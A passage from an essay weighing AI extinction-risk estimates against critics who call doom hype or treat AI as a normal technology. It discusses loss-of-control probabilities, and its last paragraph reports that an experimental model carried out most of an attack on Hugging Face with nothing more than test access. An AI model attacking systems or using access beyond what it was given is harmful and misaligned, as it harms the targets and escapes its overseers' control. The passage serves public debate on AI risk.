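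One person could give several of these answers without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of an unrestrained race. She puts the chance of losing control at 60% with a race and 10% without one, and thinks a third of such losses would end in extinction. Her overall probability of losing control is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%, and her probability of extinction is 10%. She could truthfully answer 60%, 30% or 10%, depending on the question. The average of these answers, 33%, is not her probability of any of these outcomes.

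Alexander's own figures show the same thing. He puts the overall risk at 25%, but at less than half of that if careful developers carry out a really good fallback plan. The difference is his estimate of how much good policy could reduce the risk, and averaging would hide it. All these numbers are personal judgements, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

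### Critics of the whole story

Some critics think all four camps have accepted a story they should have questioned. In *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* (Programmable Mutter), the political scientist Henry Farrell objects to a public debate about whether "machine gods" will be good or evil. He thinks *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* make nearly the same prediction about what AI will become and differ mainly in whether it obeys. He prefers to treat AI as a social and cultural technology, and wants a wider range of views to shape policy on something that not even its makers can usefully predict.

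Others see AI leaders' warnings of doom as a claim to power. In their view, a company that says its product might end the world is implying that it is extraordinarily important, and that governments should consult its executives and perhaps keep smaller rivals out of the market. The Turkish scholar Erkan Saka, who wrote the blog post on Hubinger, calls doom "a form of hype" for AI leaders. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both exaggerate what the technology can do, and distract from the harm that companies are already causing.

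People who warn of danger can gain from doing so. Proposals such as joint American and Chinese control of all advanced chips would also give a few institutions enormous power, which is a good reason to examine who would hold it. But a motive for saying something doesn't make it false. Yudkowsky and Soares want to close down the industry they are supposedly advertising, and if governments acted on Christiano's warning, the company linked to his own foundation would lose a great deal of money. Teslo, who opposes what many AI researchers want, concluded after meeting them that they were sincere.

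The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, whose sweeping effects took decades because factories and laws had to change first. They distinguish a system's ability from the power people give it, and expect much future work to consist of supervising AI. They also warn that attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted parties would concentrate power and make a single failure disastrous. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

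Slow adoption is well documented for earlier technologies, and faster research inside one AI company doesn't refute it, since hospitals and ministries still have to adopt the better model. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a system becomes dangerous only as fast as people adopt it. No customer had adopted the experimental model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and no one had given it any power beyond access to a test.
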